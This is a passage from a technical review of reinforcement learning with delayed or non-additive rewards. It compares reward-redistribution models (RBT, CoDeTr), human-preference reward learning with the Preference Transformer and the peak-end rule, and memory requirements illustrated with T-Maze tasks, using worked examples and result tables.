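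The transformer also couldn't score a full trajectory at once, because its training on short segments didn't cover the position markers for later steps. The researchers could cut a 1,000-step trajectory into five pieces of 200 steps, but then the rewards followed a repeating pattern caused by the cuts rather than the robot's behaviour. Cutting would be even worse in a task like Key, because a piece that starts after the agent has picked up the key contains no record of it. The LSTM models avoided this problem because Early and colleagues trained them on complete episodes, with the same maximum length as the episodes in which the agents later used them.

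## Experiments where the delayed reward is not a plain sum

In the tasks of Early and colleagues, a step's reward depended on earlier events, but the return was always the sum of the step rewards. In other experiments, each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, but the evaluator combines the rewards by squaring them or by favouring the highest. A model could recover every step reward and still get the delayed reward wrong by adding them up.

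### One reward for each stretch of steps

*Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, published in April 2025, studies agents that receive one reward for each stretch of consecutive steps, called a bag. For example, an evaluator might rate a self-driving car once for each section of road between two checkpoints. If every bag contains one step, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if one bag covers the whole trajectory, the agent gets a single reward at the end. The definition does not specify how the rewards for individual steps combine into the bag's reward.

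*Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) keeps the decisions in a bag separate rather than treating the bag as one large step. The agent learns the outcome of each decision before it makes the next one in the same bag, and a single large action can't use that information. The method requires a state rich enough that, given the last state and action in a bag, nothing earlier affects the bag's reward. This is state augmentation, so it requires someone to know what the state should include.

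The bagged-reward method instead divides each bag's reward among its steps. As with RUDDER, the optimal policies stay the same if the shares add up to the original reward. However, the proof assumes that each share depends only on the current state and action, which is impossible when the bag's reward is a maximum over its steps. If the shares also depend on the rest of the bag, the returns still match, but the new rewards depend on history and the agent's policy may need memory.

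### How the Reward Bag Transformer divides a bag

The Reward Bag Transformer (RBT) first passes the steps through a three-layer causal transformer, which gives each step a vector summarising the sequence so far. A final attention layer works in both directions, so a step's reward can also depend on later steps. In this layer the value for each step is a single number $v_t$, and the reward for step $t$ is a weighted average of these numbers:

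$$\hat r_t=\sum_{\ell}a_{t\ell}\,v_\ell,$$

where $a_{t\ell}$ is the attention weight from step $t$ to step $\ell$. Training reduces the squared difference between the sum of the step rewards in each bag and the bag's actual reward. The transformer also learns to predict the next state, which is meant to teach it how the environment works. After each new trajectory, the researchers update the reward model, use it to relabel the agent's stored experience, and train the agent on the new labels with soft actor-critic.

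Their main experiments used plain sums on ten simulated control tasks from MuJoCo and the DeepMind Control Suite, with six random seeds. Each bag covered 5 to 500 steps or a whole trajectory. RBT did best throughout, and with short bags it nearly matched an agent that received every reward immediately. The table gives average scores for a harder version in which bags had 100 to 200 steps and could overlap or leave gaps of up to 40 steps.

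| Task | Bagged reward used directly | Uniform redistribution (IRCR) | Randomized return decomposition (RRD) | RBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −3 | 369 | 1,324 | 5,168 |
| Hopper | 329 | 3,296 | 1,102 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 44 | 9,158 | 4,199 | 10,837 |
| Walker2d | 176 | 4,179 | 331 | 5,202 |

This is the best evidence so far that a sequence model can help even when the rewards are per-instance. RBT beat RRD, which scores steps independently, by a wide margin on all four tasks. But RBT also learned to predict states, and its performance fell when the researchers removed state prediction. It also fell when they removed the two-way attention, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah. They didn't report a version without the causal transformer, so memory's contribution is unclear.

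Longer bags produced larger training errors, mostly because the step errors in each bag are summed before they are squared. If every step in a 100-step trajectory has the same error $e$, twenty bags of 5 steps have a total squared error of $20\times(5e)^2=500e^2$, and two bags of 50 steps have $2\times(50e)^2=5{,}000e^2$. After the researchers divided by the squared bag length, the error on Ant was about the same for 25-step bags as for whole trajectories. Accurate bag totals don't guarantee accurate step rewards, however. The direct evidence on step rewards is a plot of one Hopper trajectory, in which the predicted rewards followed the trend of the true ones.

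RBT took 22 hours to train, compared with 21 for RRD and one for uniform redistribution. It spent most of that time relabelling stored experience.

A bag's reward can also be divided among its steps without training a model to predict that reward. *EBaReT* (2025), which deals with automated bidding for advertisements, uses a discriminator's score for each step's state and action to compute a positive weight for that step. It then divides the bag's reward in proportion to the weights. With weights of 1, 3 and 1, a bag reward of 10 is divided into 2, 6 and 2. The shares always add up to the bag's reward, but each share depends on the other steps in the bag.

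### Separate rewards and weights

Tang and colleagues, most of whom also worked on RBT, make the aggregation rule explicit in their Composite Delayed Reward Transformer (CoDeTr). It predicts the reward of a stretch $\tau$ as

$$\hat R(\tau)=\sum_{t\in\tau}w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad w_t=\sum_{i\in\tau}a_{it}.$$

The step reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole stretch. The weight is the total attention that step $t$ receives from all steps in the stretch, including itself. Each step distributes a total attention of 1, so the weights in a stretch of $n$ steps add up to $n$.

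Suppose the step rewards are 2, 5 and 3, and the attention is as follows:

| Attention from | to step 1 | to step 2 | to step 3 | Weighted average of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Weight | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | |

The predicted total is 0.4 × 2 + 2.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 12.8. Equal weights would have given 10.

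The three numbers in the last column of the table also add up to 12.8, and they would be RBT's step rewards if its $v_t$ were 2, 5 and 3. Apart from how far the attention reaches, the two models therefore compute the total with the same formula, and differ in which part of it serves as the step reward. RBT isn't limited to sums of independent scores, because the numbers it adds already contain the attention weights. Tang and colleagues describe RBT as assuming an equally weighted sum, which is true only of its last operation.

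CoDeTr's agent doesn't learn from $\hat r_t$ either. To label a step, Tang and colleagues give the model up to 100 of the most recent steps and use the attention layer's output, which corresponds to the last column. The input doesn't include later steps, so if the stretch in the example begins the episode, step 1 can attend only to itself and gets 2 instead of 4.2. Step 2 gets 4.67 and step 3 still gets 4.1, so the agent's rewards add up to about 10.8 and no longer match the predicted total. With a delay of 500 steps, the input for the end of the stretch also leaves out the beginning, and in a task like Key it could leave out the step where the agent picked up the key.

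### Three ways to combine ordinary rewards

Tang and colleagues tested CoDeTr on three MuJoCo tasks and two from the DeepMind Control Suite, with delays of 5, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps. They took the environments' own step rewards $r_t$, hid them from the agent, and combined them in three new ways. For rewards of 2, 5 and 3, the totals are:

| Rule | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, for comparison | $\sum_t r_t$ | 10 |
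| SumSquare | $\sum_t \lvert r_t\rvert\, r_t$ | 38 |
| SquareSum | $\lvert\sum_t r_t\rvert\,\sum_t r_t$ | 100 |
| Max | $\sum_t \dfrac{n\,e^{3r_t}}{\sum_j e^{3r_j}}\,r_t$ | 14.98 |

Every $r_t$ depends only on the current state and action, so the experiments test whether a model can learn an aggregation rule, not whether it can remember a key or a switch. A per-instance scorer with the right aggregation rule would fit all of these totals exactly without any memory, but none of the competing methods had this design.

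A per-instance model can fit SumSquare by adding its scores, for example by giving the three steps scores of 4, 25 and 9. So if a method like RRD does badly on SumSquare, its assumption of a sum can't be the reason. One possible reason is that squaring makes the rewards differ more from step to step, and Ren and colleagues showed that RRD's loss penalises such differences.

SquareSum isn't additive, because the value of a step depends on the rest of the stretch. Raising one reward by 1 increases a total of 100 to 121, but a total of 0 only to 1. A sequence model can handle this by tracking the running sum. In the example, the squared running sums are 4, 49 and 100, so step rewards of 4, 45 and 51 give the right total.

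Max is close to $n$ times the highest reward when the rewards are far apart, as in the table, where 14.98 is nearly 3 × 5. For rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 it gives 1.14, which is closer to the plain sum of 1 than to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The total can also fall when a step improves. With two steps worth 0 and 1 the total is 1.91, but if the first step improves to 0.3 the total falls to 1.85, because the step worth 1 loses some of its weight.

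### Results with the new totals

Tang and colleagues report that when the delayed reward was not a plain sum, CoDeTr did best in most environments, while the performance of methods that assume an equally weighted sum of Markovian rewards dropped significantly. On plain sums, CoDeTr was comparable with the best existing methods at delays of 25, 100 and 500 steps. They published exact scores for Ant at delays of 25 to 200 steps, on a scale where 1 is the highest achievable total.

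| Rule | IRCR | RRD | RBT | CoDeTr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| SumSquare | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| SquareSum | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Max | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Scores under different rules aren't directly comparable. An agent that earns 55% of the highest possible reward at every step scores 0.55 on the plain sum and on Max, but 0.30 on the two squared rules. By the same calculation, RRD's 0.33 on plain sums would become 0.11 under the squared rules, so its scores of 0.03 and 0.06 are a real decline, but a smaller one than the drop from 0.33 suggests.

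Max allows a more direct comparison. RRD's score fell by 0.11 there, but its score on plain sums had a standard deviation of 0.21, so the decline on this task could be chance. Uniform redistribution already scored close to zero on plain sums, so it had little room to fall.

CoDeTr's advantage over RBT is clearest on the two squared rules. On Max the difference was 0.06, less than either method's standard deviation, although CoDeTr still did better in the researchers' paired t-test. RBT came second under all three new rules, which is consistent with the similarity of the two formulas. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* reports that RBT outperformed the older methods in most environments under the same three rules.

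The experiment in that appendix used six random seeds, whereas Tang and colleagues used six for plain sums but only three for the new totals. It supports the general result that transformers of this type can handle these totals, but it doesn't include CoDeTr. The submission history of the paper by Tang and colleagues lists only the original version, from October 2024, so the case for CoDeTr over RBT depends on the three seeds.

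They also plotted the learned weights for Ant with 25-step delays. The weights stayed near 1 for plain sums, but for Max they peaked close to the steps with the highest true rewards. This suggests that CoDeTr learned something like the actual rule, at least on the trajectories shown.

The agents' policies used only the current state. Under Max, an agent that has just had an excellent step can do worse until the next delayed reward without reducing that reward, but these policies could not take earlier steps into account. This probably mattered little, since a robot that moves well at every step does well under every rule. A task where the agent has to do worse on some steps to make one step exceptional would be a harder test.

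### Changing the value function instead

In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2022) change what the agent's Q-values depend on instead of training a separate reward model. Suppose two stretches end with the same state and action, and this last step contributes 1 in both. The earlier steps contributed 9 in one stretch and 1 in the other, so the agent receives 10 and 2. An ordinary Q-value depends only on the last state and action, so it averages the two. If the stored data come from older policies with a different mix of histories, the average changes even though the last step contributes the same amount.

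Han and colleagues therefore let the Q-value depend on everything since the last payment, and split it into two parts:

$$Q(\text{stretch so far})=H(\text{earlier steps})+C(s_t,a_t).$$

In the example, $H$ can be 9 or 1, while $C$ is 1 in both cases. All the actions available at a given moment share the same history, so $H$ doesn't affect which action is best. The policy therefore learns from $C$ alone, which makes its updates less noisy. An extra term in the loss trains $H$ to match the observed reward once the stretch is complete. In the simplest version, $H$ is a sum of scores for single steps, which makes it a per-instance reward model inside the value function.

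The split is only approximate for most non-additive totals. Under SquareSum, a step worth 5 raises the total by 24 more than a step worth 3 if the earlier rewards add up to 2, and by 44 more if they add up to 7. $C$ must assign the same difference in both cases, but it can still rank the two steps correctly.

The method relies on the reward being *past-invariant*, which Han and colleagues define as the better of two continuations being better whatever came before. Sums and SquareSum meet this condition. The Key task doesn't, because "key, treasure" is better than "treasure, treasure" for an agent without the key but worse for one that already has it. The method therefore suits unusual aggregation rules better than rewards that depend on earlier events.

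Even when the condition holds, the best action can depend on past rewards if outcomes are random. Suppose the total is the square of the sum, and the agent can take a certain 2 or a gamble that gives 0 or 3.6 with equal probability. If it has collected nothing so far, the gamble is better, with an expected total of 6.48 against 4. If it has already collected 10, the certain 2 is better, with 144 against 142.48. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some past-invariant rewards require a policy with memory, but they give their policies only the current state and the number of steps since the last reward was delivered. Their convergence proof also requires the ranking of actions to stay the same after averaging over random futures, which it doesn't in this example.

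The experiments tested the method on MuJoCo tasks with seven seeds. When the delayed reward was a plain sum delivered every 15 to 20 steps, the method learned faster and more reliably than a recurrent network that estimated the whole Q-value. The best version of $H$ scored single steps and pairs of neighbouring steps. It slightly outperformed a version with a recurrent network, so more memory didn't help here. With rewards every 20 steps, the agents performed nearly as well as agents that received immediate rewards. The method also outperformed ordinary soft actor-critic and the recurrent Q-value network on delayed rewards based on a maximum and a square.

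Han and colleagues report that the method still works on plain sums with 60 steps between rewards. Tang and colleagues found that it was effective only for short delays and that its performance dropped sharply as delays grew, and the RBT experiments showed the same pattern. On Ant, it scored between −0.03 and 0.02 under all four rules in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Those tests included delays as short as 25 steps, so the method seems to have failed even at that length, although Han and colleagues had reported good results on Ant with 20-step delays. It was also the slowest method in the RBT comparison, at 30 hours. Neither group determined whether it performs poorly at long delays because $H$ has to summarise more steps or because of the split itself.

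## Experiments with human judgements

When a program computes the delayed reward, researchers know in advance whether a sum of independent scores can fit it. But a person choosing the better of two clips of a robot follows no known formula. They may weigh every moment equally or decide based on a single fall.

### From choices to step rewards

Most work on learning rewards from choices uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each option a value $u$ and sets the probability that a person prefers option 1 to

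$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}.$$

Under this formula, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either of two clips with equal values, and an 88% chance of preferring a clip with value 3 to one with value 1. The formula doesn't specify how to calculate a clip's value, $u$. Christiano and colleagues, and most researchers after them, set $u$ to the sum of a per-instance model's scores, which assumes that steps are independent and count equally. *Preference Transformer* questions both assumptions. People watch a clip in order, so an early event can influence how they rate later ones, and some moments matter more to them than others.

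To train the model, researchers set a label $y$ to 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. They then minimise

$$-\big[y\log P+(1-y)\log(1-P)\big].$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $u_1$ is $P-y$. Suppose the model gives the first clip an 88% chance and the person chooses it. Training then pushes the score of every step in that clip up with a strength of 0.12, and every step in the other clip down with the same strength. If the person chooses the second clip, the directions reverse and the strength is 0.88. Steps that the person never noticed get the same push as the step that decided the choice. The network can learn which step was decisive only from many clips in which that step occurs alongside different ones.

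### The peak-end rule

Psychologists have a reason to doubt the equal weights. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked participants to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, participants held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C. Most still found the warmer water painful, but less so. When they could choose which trial to repeat, most participants chose the longer one.

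A model that adds up pain predicts the opposite, that people will prefer the short trial. If each second at 14 °C scores $-a$ and each second in the warming water scores $-b$, the short trial totals $-60a$ and the long one $-60a-30b$. The model can rank the long trial higher only if $b$ is negative, which would give painful water a positive score. If staying dry scores 0, an agent trained on these scores would keep people's hands in 15 °C water for as long as it could.

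Robot clips usually have equal lengths, so this case doesn't come up, but the weights a judge gives to different steps still matter. Suppose a judge averages the best step and the last step. A clip with step values 1, 6 and 3 gets 4.5, and one with 4, 4 and 4 gets 4, so the judge picks the first clip although its sum is lower. A per-instance model could fit that choice by scoring the 6 above its true value. But the judge also prefers 1, 3, 6 to 1, 6, 3, and a model that scores each step independently can't fit this preference, because both clips contain the same steps and so have the same sum.

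The peak-end rule doesn't make the step values depend on history. The pain in each second depends on the water in that second, and only the aggregation rule is unusual. It's uncertain how far the peak-end rule applies to judgements of robots, because the participants were judging their own pain, whereas a labeller watches a robot for a few seconds and has little time to forget anything.

### How the Preference Transformer weighs moments

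The Preference Transformer drops both assumptions. It computes a reward $\hat r_t$ from the steps so far and a weight $w_t$ from the whole clip, as Tang and colleagues later did in CoDeTr. In CoDeTr the weights add up to the number of steps, but in the Preference Transformer they add up to 1, so the clip's value $u=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$ is a weighted average of the rewards.

The training update for step $t$ is now proportional to $w_t$, so steps with little weight get small updates. In a plotted example from a maze, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal. In another clip, they peaked when it flipped over. The rewards instead rose as the robot approached the goal and fell after the flip.

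To train an agent, the researchers feed the model the last 100 steps and use $\hat r_t$ as the reward, without the weights.

### Whether the agent should inherit the bias

The weights help the model explain the choices, but the agent then learns from the moments without them. Leaving them out implies a position on whether an agent should copy a labeller's bias, although the paper doesn't present it that way.

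The cold-water trials show why someone might want this. An agent that learned to produce the preferred trial would add 30 seconds of pain. That is a mistake if the aim is to reduce suffering, even though the participants chose that trial. But a clinic that needs patients to return for a second procedure might care more about how they remember the first. We can't tell from the participants' choices alone which of these aims the designer has.

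Giving extra weight to one moment isn't always a bias. A robot that falls over in the last second of a clip won't make any progress afterwards, so a labeller who bases their judgement on the fall may be taking the future into account. The labelling instructions for the maze were likewise to rank a fallen robot lower even if it was closer to the goal.

Early and colleagues argued that a reward model has to include the bias in either case, and the arithmetic supports this. A model that can't represent unequal weights will distort its step rewards to fit the choices. But even a model with weights may not fully separate them from the step rewards. For example, step rewards of 2, 5 and 3 with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a value of 4, and so do step rewards of 1.2, 9 and 1.8 with equal weights. The choices fit both explanations, but under the second, the agent's reward includes the exaggerated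 peak of 9.

### Results with human labels

The researchers tested three reward models on 12 datasets of behaviour recorded in simulation. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion tasks involve the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin.

They labelled the clips themselves, making 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset between clips of 100 steps (three seconds). Each reward model then scored every recorded step, and an agent learned from the scored recordings using implicit Q-learning (IQL), which doesn't require trying out new behaviour. The LSTM used the skip-connection design of Early and colleagues with a larger hidden state, and was retrained on choices.

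Each number in the table is an average over four datasets, with eight training runs per dataset. For AntMaze and locomotion, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of an expert. For manipulation, the numbers are percentage success rates.

| Tasks | Per-instance network | LSTM | Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
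| Robot manipulation | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

The transformer beat the per-instance network on 10 of the 12 datasets. The LSTM beat the per-instance network on six and lost on six. The LSTM's higher average on AntMaze comes entirely from one medium-sized maze, where it scored 62.88 against 31.13. It did worse than the per-instance network in both large mazes. If memory were what mattered for human judgements, the LSTM should have improved on the per-instance network too. The transformer also differs in attention, weights and size, and the comparison includes neither a transformer with equal weights nor a per-instance network with learned weights.

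A single dataset can also produce most of the difference between two averages. On *hopper-medium-replay*, which contains everything a partly trained Hopper agent did while it was learning, the per-instance network scored 11.56 and the transformer scored 84.54. This gap accounts for about 86% of the transformer's lead in locomotion.

One demonstration did require history. The researchers used 300 comparisons to teach Hopper a double backflip, collecting new behaviour as the agent learned. A single frame doesn't show how many times the robot has turned, and the agent with the per-instance network failed to learn the backflip. Including the number of rotations in the state would have given that network the missing information.

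### The same clips with computed labels

The researchers repeated the comparison with labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher sum of task rewards. These labels fit the per-instance model's assumptions exactly.

| Tasks | Per-instance network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| Locomotion | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| Robot manipulation | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |

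In locomotion, the per-instance network and the transformer did equally well on computed labels. With human labels, the per-instance network lost 17 points and the transformer gained nearly 4. One would expect this if people don't simply add up independent scores.

In AntMaze, by contrast, the transformer led by 29 points with human labels and by 24 when the labels were plain sums, so most of its advantage there must come from something other than the way people judge. The researchers suggest that the transformer uses history to produce rewards that are easier to learn from.

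People's judgements of the same clips often differed from the program's. In one case, the program chose a robot that was nearer the goal but lying on its back. The person valued that state differently, and the disagreement doesn't show a need for memory because the robot's current position already shows that it has flipped.

### A policy with one extra number

The agents' policies used only the current state, even when the rewards depended on history. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) calls this combination theoretically inconsistent because the learning algorithm assumes that the current state and action determine the reward.

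In an appendix, the Preference Transformer researchers gave some history to the policy and to the networks that estimate future reward. Average scores for the transformer's agents fell from 49.35 to 37.79 on AntMaze and from 83.72 to 76.91 on locomotion. Those for the LSTM's agents fell from 24.29 to 19.96 on AntMaze and from 70.98 to 51.92 on locomotion. The researchers attribute the drop to IQL, which was designed for policies without history and had its settings tuned for them.

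The test was also very limited, because the only history it added was the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. In the Key task, an agent couldn't tell from a reward of 0 on the previous step whether it had picked up the key. We therefore can't conclude much from the drop in scores about policies with a proper memory.

### Tuning the per-instance network

Hejna and Sadigh used the same human labels for locomotion and manipulation but built their own per-instance network, which they tuned carefully. They trained it on random subsections of the clips as well as the full clips, so if a person preferred one clip to another, the network also learned to prefer parts of the first to parts of the second. They consider this unsuitable for models that depend on history, because a subsection may leave out an event needed to judge the rest.

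The new network averaged 87.8 on the four locomotion datasets and 79.7 on the four manipulation datasets. The published averages were 62.4 and 72.8 for the original per-instance network, and 83.7 and 74.7 for the transformer. The new network is simpler than the transformer, with about 350,000 parameters to the transformer's 2.9 million, and beat it on five of the eight datasets.

This result shows that much of the original gap on these tasks reflected how well the per-instance network was trained. It doesn't show that the per-instance network is the better design, because Hejna and Sadigh took the transformer's scores from the original paper and didn't tune the transformer in the same way. They also didn't test AntMaze, where the gap was largest.

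Their own method, inverse preference learning, has no reward network. It trains the Q-values directly on the choices and computes the reward from them. If an action has a Q-value of 10 and the discounted value of what follows is 7, the implied reward is 3. This reward depends only on the current state and action, so the method is per-instance too. It averaged 79.1 on locomotion and 79.3 on manipulation.

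*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) later compared this method with the Preference Transformer on labels computed by summing task rewards. The transformer had a higher average success rate on four tasks from the Meta-World robotics benchmark (91.7% against 82.9%), but a lower rate on lifting the cube (68.8% against 92.4%) and moving the can (35.6% against 50.8%). Because the labels were computed from rewards, these differences reflect learning rather than human judgement.

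### Labels from crowd workers

The Preference Transformer's labellers knew robotics well and understood the purpose of the experiment. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They gave each worker written instructions and five examples with explanations, and discarded labels from workers who did poorly on clips that experts had already judged.

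The experiments compared a per-instance network with a transformer modelled on the Preference Transformer, combining each with three algorithms that learn from recordings (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). Each table cell gives averages over three training runs, first for the per-instance network and then for the transformer. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand.

| Tasks | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
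| MuJoCo locomotion | 73.29 / 69.09 | 50.14 / 55.65 | 51.86 / 71.76 |
| AntMaze | 55.94 / 56.12 | 37.06 / 50.14 | 23.75 / 25.43 |
| Adroit | 49.33 / 54.08 | 40.20 / 42.22 | 1.83 / 5.62 |

The transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine cells. Yuan and colleagues find it more stable and better on average, particularly when task rewards are rare. They suggest that it captures the key events people base their judgements on.

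With IQL, however, the large gap on AntMaze disappears. Over the original four mazes, the per-instance network averages 51.7, up from 20.2 in the original experiment, and the transformer averages 51.1, up from 49.4. Since both experiments used the same learning algorithm and human labels, a network that scores steps independently can evidently do well in these mazes.

The strongest sign that human labels favour the transformer comes from TD3BC on locomotion. With labels computed from task rewards, the per-instance network scored 74.8 and the transformer 63.3. With human labels, the per-instance network scored 51.9 and the transformer 71.8. CQL shows the same tendency much more weakly. With IQL, the per-instance network led by about 4 points under both kinds of label. The effect of a fixed property of human judgement should not depend this much on the algorithm that trains the agent, so part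 of the difference must come from how each algorithm responds to errors in the rewards.

### Unstable scores and a fault in the maze

The results for *hopper-medium-replay* show how unreliable single comparisons are. In the original experiment, the transformer scored 84.54 and the per-instance network 11.56. With crowd labels and the same algorithm, the per-instance network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.65. An, Lee and colleagues (2023, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*) reran the Preference Transformer with its published code and labels, and it scored 59.7, with a standard deviation of 25.8. With 200 labels instead of 500, the agent learned to stand still.

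One possible cause is that choices between clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to the reward at every step. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a high constant makes it worthwhile just to stay upright. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, and with IQL and crowd labels, the two reward models scored within 1.5 points of each other on all three HalfCheetah datasets.

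An and colleagues left out AntMaze because of a fault in the benchmark. In the recordings, the goal moves to a random place in each episode, but in the test environment it always stays in the same place. The best behaviour according to the recordings is therefore to visit all the possible goals quickly, while the best behaviour in the test is to go straight to the fixed goal. The fault affected every reward model, so it doesn't explain why the transformer did better, but it means a higher AntMaze score isn't necessarily evidence that a reward is closer to what the labellers wanted.

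### Predicting the choice without step rewards

An and colleagues doubt that researchers should try to recover step rewards from choices. People may look at one part of a clip and ignore the rest. In a test on Hopper, the rewards that a trained Preference Transformer assigned matched the true rewards poorly.

Their alternative uses a transformer only to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. It produces a vector for each step and combines the vectors into a single score for the whole clip, so it never has to divide that score among the steps. The policy then learns to choose actions close to those in the preferred clip and further from those in the other one. The transformer often predicted a strong preference between two clips that overlapped almost completely, so the loss includes an extra term to prevent this.

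On six locomotion datasets this method averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the rerun Preference Transformer with IQL. On two datasets with a robot hand turning a pen, it averaged 75.7, compared with 48.0 for the same baseline and 52.6 for agents trained on the true task reward. Adding the overlap term to the Preference Transformer raised its pen score only to 51.8, so most of the gain came from something else. The policy itself used only the current state. An and colleagues didn't try a predictor that adds up independent step scores, so the gain may come from skipping the step rewards rather than from the transformer's memory of the clip.

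## Agents with and without memory

In most of the preference experiments, the agents chose each action from the current state alone, even when their rewards depended on the past. How much this limits an agent depends on the task, because a policy without memory must respond in the same way to two situations that look identical. A task in which the agent observes only part of the state is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. AIhub's *Recurrent model-free RL can be a strong baseline for many POMDPs* (2022) attributes the difficulty of POMDPs to the agent having to learn both inference (estimating the current state from the history) and control (choosing actions) at once. An accurate reward model helps with control, but the policy still has to get an estimate of the state from somewhere.

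### One junction, two right answers

Suppose a robot stands at a junction, with a key room on the left and a treasure room on the right. It observes only that it is at the junction. In half of all episodes, it has picked up a key on the way. It makes one move and earns a reward of 1 for going right with a key or left without one.

Without memory, a policy that goes right with probability $p$ earns $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$ on average, whatever $p$ is. A policy with one bit of memory, set to 1 when the robot picks up a key, earns 1.

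Randomness does help if the robot controls whether it has the key. Suppose it starts at the junction without a key and makes two moves, returning to the junction after the first. It earns 1 if it reaches the treasure room with the key. Always going left or always going right earns 0. A random policy succeeds if it goes left and then right, which has probability $(1-p)p$. This probability is highest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.25. With one bit of memory, the robot again earns 1.

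In longer episodes, a random policy can do nearly as well. With $n$ moves and $p=0.5$, the robot fails only if all its moves to the right come before all its moves to the left. This describes $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible sequences, so the success rate with ten moves is 98.9%. The robot needs four moves on average instead of two, which is a disadvantage only when speed matters. But if entering the treasure room without the key ended the episode, the best random policy would go left about 77% of the time and succeed in only 70% of ten-move episodes.

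Even if the reward model scores every one of these visits correctly, the result is the same. A learning algorithm without memory averages the value of going right over visits with and without the key, and this average changes with the policy. If the robot usually goes left, it usually has the key, so the average is high. Once it has learned to go right, it rarely has the key, and the average falls. The agents that Early and colleagues trained on the true reward without the hidden state faced this problem.

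### How far back a decision looks and how late its reward comes

The junction tests memory, but many memory experiments also delay the reward, so an agent's failure could come from either the memory demand or the delay. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate length for each.

The *memory length* of a policy is the smallest number of recent observations that determine its choice of action. If a robot picked up a key 30 steps ago and has seen nothing relevant since, a good policy needs a memory length of about 30. The memory lengths of rewards and transitions are similarly defined by how much recent history is needed to predict the expected reward or the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that some optimal policy has a memory length no greater than the larger of these two.

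The *credit-assignment length* measures how long it takes for a good action to pay off. Let $G_n(h,a)$ be the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its policy. The credit-assignment length after $h$ is the smallest $n$ for which a best action $a^*$ satisfies

$$G_n(h,a^*)>G_n(h,a')\quad\text{for every action } a' \text{ that is not a best action}.$$

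The value for a whole task is the longest such wait along the path of an optimal policy. If there are several optimal policies, it is the smallest of their longest waits.

They estimated these lengths by hand for many existing tasks. In the table, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode.

| Task | Memory length of the best policy | Bound from rewards and transitions | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
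| Passive T-Maze | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Key-to-Door | short | $T$ | $T$ |
| MuJoCo with the whole reward at the end | 1 | $T$ | $T$ |
| PyBullet robots with only positions visible | 2 | 2 | short |

The MuJoCo row is the case of pure delay. The single reward at the end depends on the entire episode, so the bound is $T$, but the best policy needs only the current state. So when the reward is a delayed sum, the bound is a poor estimate of how much history the policy needs.

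In Key-to-Door, the agent can take a key in the first phase, collects apples in the second and reaches a door in the third, where the payoff depends on whether it has the key. A reward model that scores the arrival at the door therefore needs a memory of whether the agent took the key. The policy has little need for that memory, because by the third phase it is too late to fetch the key, and going to the door is the best choice either way. History-dependent rewards require a policy with memory only when the best action for the same observation depends on the history, as it does at the junction.

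### The same maze with and without a late reward

T-shaped mazes have long been used to test memory. Ni and colleagues list one with episodes of up to 70 steps, from Bakker's 2001 paper on reinforcement learning with LSTMs, and a 2021 version with episodes of up to 200 steps. In both, the best policy needs a memory as long as the episode, and the reward for the first good decision comes only at the end.

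Their own two mazes separate these requirements. A long corridor leads to a junction with two possible goals. A signal visible only from the left end of the corridor shows which goal is correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it reaches that goal.

In the *Passive T-Maze*, the agent starts at the signal. It receives a small penalty at every step on which it is behind schedule (0.25 in a five-step episode, for example), so any wrong move in the corridor is penalized immediately. The only difficulty is remembering the signal until the end. In the *Active T-Maze*, the agent starts one step to the right of the signal and should first step left to see it, but this brings no benefit until the agent chooses a goal. A policy without memory earns at most 0.5 in either maze.

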